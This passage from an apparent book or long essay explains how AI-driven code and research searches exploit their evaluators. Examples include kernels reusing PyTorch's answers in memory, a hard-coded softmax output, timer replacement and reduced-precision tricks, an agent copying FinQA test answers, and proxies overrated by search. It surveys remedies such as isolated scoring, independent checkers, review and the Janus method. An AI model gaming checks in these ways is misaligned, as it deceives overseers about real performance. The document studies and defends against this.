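In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search that writes GPU kernels. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, but outside analysts couldn't confirm them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a company statement saying the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI apologised and tightened its evaluator.

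The statement doesn't explain the exploit, but *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana AI had used. The evaluator ran the PyTorch version first and the new kernel immediately after. The kernel could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answers still in it, and would then pass even if it computed only part of the output. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that did nothing and passed by reusing memory. New inputs wouldn't have exposed them, because PyTorch wrote the correct answers for each new input just before the kernel ran. *Kevin* fixed the flaw by running the new kernel first.

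Sakana AI's developers later described the benchmark's problems more fully in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and found an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 after they excluded flawed tasks. They list 88 flawed tasks, most of them only because the PyTorch version is inefficient, so the fall reflects weak baselines as well as exploits. For example, a kernel for multiplying by a diagonal matrix was 51 times faster than PyTorch mainly because the PyTorch code for that task was slow.

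Another kernel was 124 times faster on a task that includes a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list in this task had only one number, so its share was always 1 and the final output was the same for every input. The kernel wrote in the 1 without computing it. Its answers were correct for every input of that shape, but it would fail on longer lists. The evaluator checked the answers but not whether the task required the work it was supposed to measure.

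Lange and colleagues also found some ordinary overfitting. Two kernels for simple operations lost speed on input shapes that the search hadn't used, while one for a more complex block of an image classifier kept its speed advantage. Testing on new shapes was enough to reveal the overfitting because the timings were sound.

### What each remedy can catch

The failures described so far need different remedies. The table compares three of them.

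| Flaw | New examples, same evaluator | Scoring outside the candidate's reach | Independent second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule omits transactions | no | no | yes, if it counts them |
| Script's scoring can't match the labels | no | yes | yes |
| Areas are wrong between sample points | only if the sample points change | no | yes |
| Kernel reuses the correct answers | no | yes | yes |
| Task has a constant answer | no | no | no |

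Exact verification is the strongest remedy when the problem allows it, as in the circle packing with its 429 inequalities. It is often slow, so a search may use a quick approximate check on candidates and run the exact one only at the end. The final result is then protected, but the search can use most of its budget on candidates that the exact check will reject.

A proof can go further than a numerical check. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a grid. Deep Think derived formulas for the sizes of its three-dimensional constructions, and the researchers compared these with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, another Google system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof that the Lean proof checker could verify. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare and the proof was too difficult for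 AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Even a perfect proof covers only the problem as written, so an exact check of the softmax task would still have accepted the kernel that hard-coded the 1.

A second checker should be written from the task description, not from the first evaluator's code. A copy of the transaction scheduler's validity check would have the same omission. For a problem about overlapping triangles, the AlphaEvolve team calculated areas with a geometry library and then confirmed them by sampling large numbers of points, a method with different weaknesses. The second checker is most informative if the search doesn't use its scores. Otherwise, the search can find candidates that exploit both checkers, just as it can overfit a prompt to a selection set.

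**Scoring outside the agent's workspace** prevents a candidate from changing or reusing the evaluator. AIRA2 scores scripts in a separate container, and *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy checks in processes that the kernel can't reach. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, 134 submissions replaced functions such as the timer to report false running times. But the most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Running the evaluator in a separate process doesn't prevent this. In total, the benchmark's runtime checks and LLM reviewers rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%.

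Separate scoring also can't stop an agent from finding the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from AIRS-Bench, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the solutions, they found that only six of the 11 were clean. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, while the best published score was 0.78. Questions written after the run would have exposed this exploit, because the agent had copied answers and had not tampered with the scoring.

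**Reading the winning program** takes little effort compared with the search, and it would expose the one-transaction scheduler in minutes. It works less well on programs like FunSearch's Weibull rule, which experts could understand only by running it. An LLM can help, but the three LLM verifiers that Lange and colleagues built to spot different kinds of error in kernels were 73% to 82% accurate. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, asking agents to criticise their own work cut the rate of reward hacking by 17 to 19 points in some KernelBench settings, but it had no consistent effect on a second benchmark and sometimes made things worse.

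Repeated reviewing can also let an exploit through. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed Sakana AI's archive by taking the fastest kernel marked correct for each problem, rejecting it if it gamed the benchmark, and moving on to the next. Suppose the five fastest kernels are all exploits and the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing each one. The chance of accepting one is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The reviewer is part of the selection process, so its errors favour exploits, as the evaluator's do. Combining review with other checks is therefore safer. For example, *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two LLMs audit 453 kernels that had already passed hidden tests with four kinds of input.

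Testing a program in real use can catch flaws in the task that everyone overlooked when writing it. A team can install a new kernel in its own software and time the whole program, or let a new scheduler handle real transactions and count how many finish. These tests take extra time and resources, which matters most when even one evaluation takes hours or days.

### When the evaluator is a learned approximation

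Testing a battery-charging plan on physical cells takes about four days, so a search can't test every candidate that way. A common solution is to score candidates with a proxy, a fast model trained on a small number of real results. The proxy may be accurate near those results and wrong elsewhere, and a search that maximises the proxy's score will tend to select candidates whose scores are too high.

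Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, show a search exploiting its evaluator in work on a fluorescent protein. They trained a proxy for fluorescence on variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search over more distant ones. As the search moved away from the training data, the proxy's scores rose to about 5.6, while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Held-out variants close to the natural protein would not have revealed the problem, because the proxy was accurate there.

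Janus treats every proxy score as provisional:

1. A language model writes a new candidate, using only parents that have passed the real evaluation.
2. Several proxies score the candidate, which then waits in a pool. It can't become a parent or the winner yet.
3. At regular intervals, Janus picks a candidate for real evaluation. It favours high predicted quality but also gives weight to uncertainty and novelty. Occasionally it tests a candidate that the proxies haven't ranked, in case they all undervalue something good.
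4. Janus discards the candidate's proxy scores and then runs the real evaluation. The candidate joins the population only if the real result is valid.
5. The new result is used to update the proxies and to decide how much influence each one has.

The proxies are also programs written by a language model, which can build in knowledge of the physics before there is much data. A proxy starts with a credit $F_0$, based on how well it ranks candidates with known results. After $n$ of the candidates that it recommended have had a real evaluation, its credit becomes

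$$F = \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\,F_0 + \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,g,$$

where $g$ measures how often and how much those candidates improved on the best so far, and $\kappa$ controls how quickly this record takes over. Suppose a proxy starts at 0.9, but the search has found a way to exploit it, so $g$ is only 0.1. With $\kappa = 5$, its credit drops to 0.5 after five real evaluations and 0.3 after 15. Janus keeps separate credits for different groups of similar programs, since a proxy can be reliable for one group and not for another.

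Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a simpler search that sent every candidate to the real evaluator, running each method three times on five tasks. The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Splitting light by wavelength | 48 | 40 |
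| Chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Perishable stock | 29 | 5 |

The average saving is 59%, although Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the rule that keeps candidates provisional, because no version let proxy scores admit a candidate to the population. The rule's main benefit follows from the design, since a candidate that exploits a proxy can waste a real evaluation but can't win without a good real score.

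That protection depends on the accuracy of the real evaluator, which was a simulation in all five tasks. In the battery task, it simulated 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, then used another predictor to estimate the battery's lifetime. A charging plan that exploited an error in the simulation or the predictor would pass every check in Janus, and only tests on physical cells would expose it. The stock task also scored every policy on the same 36 simulated episodes, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's score would require new episodes.
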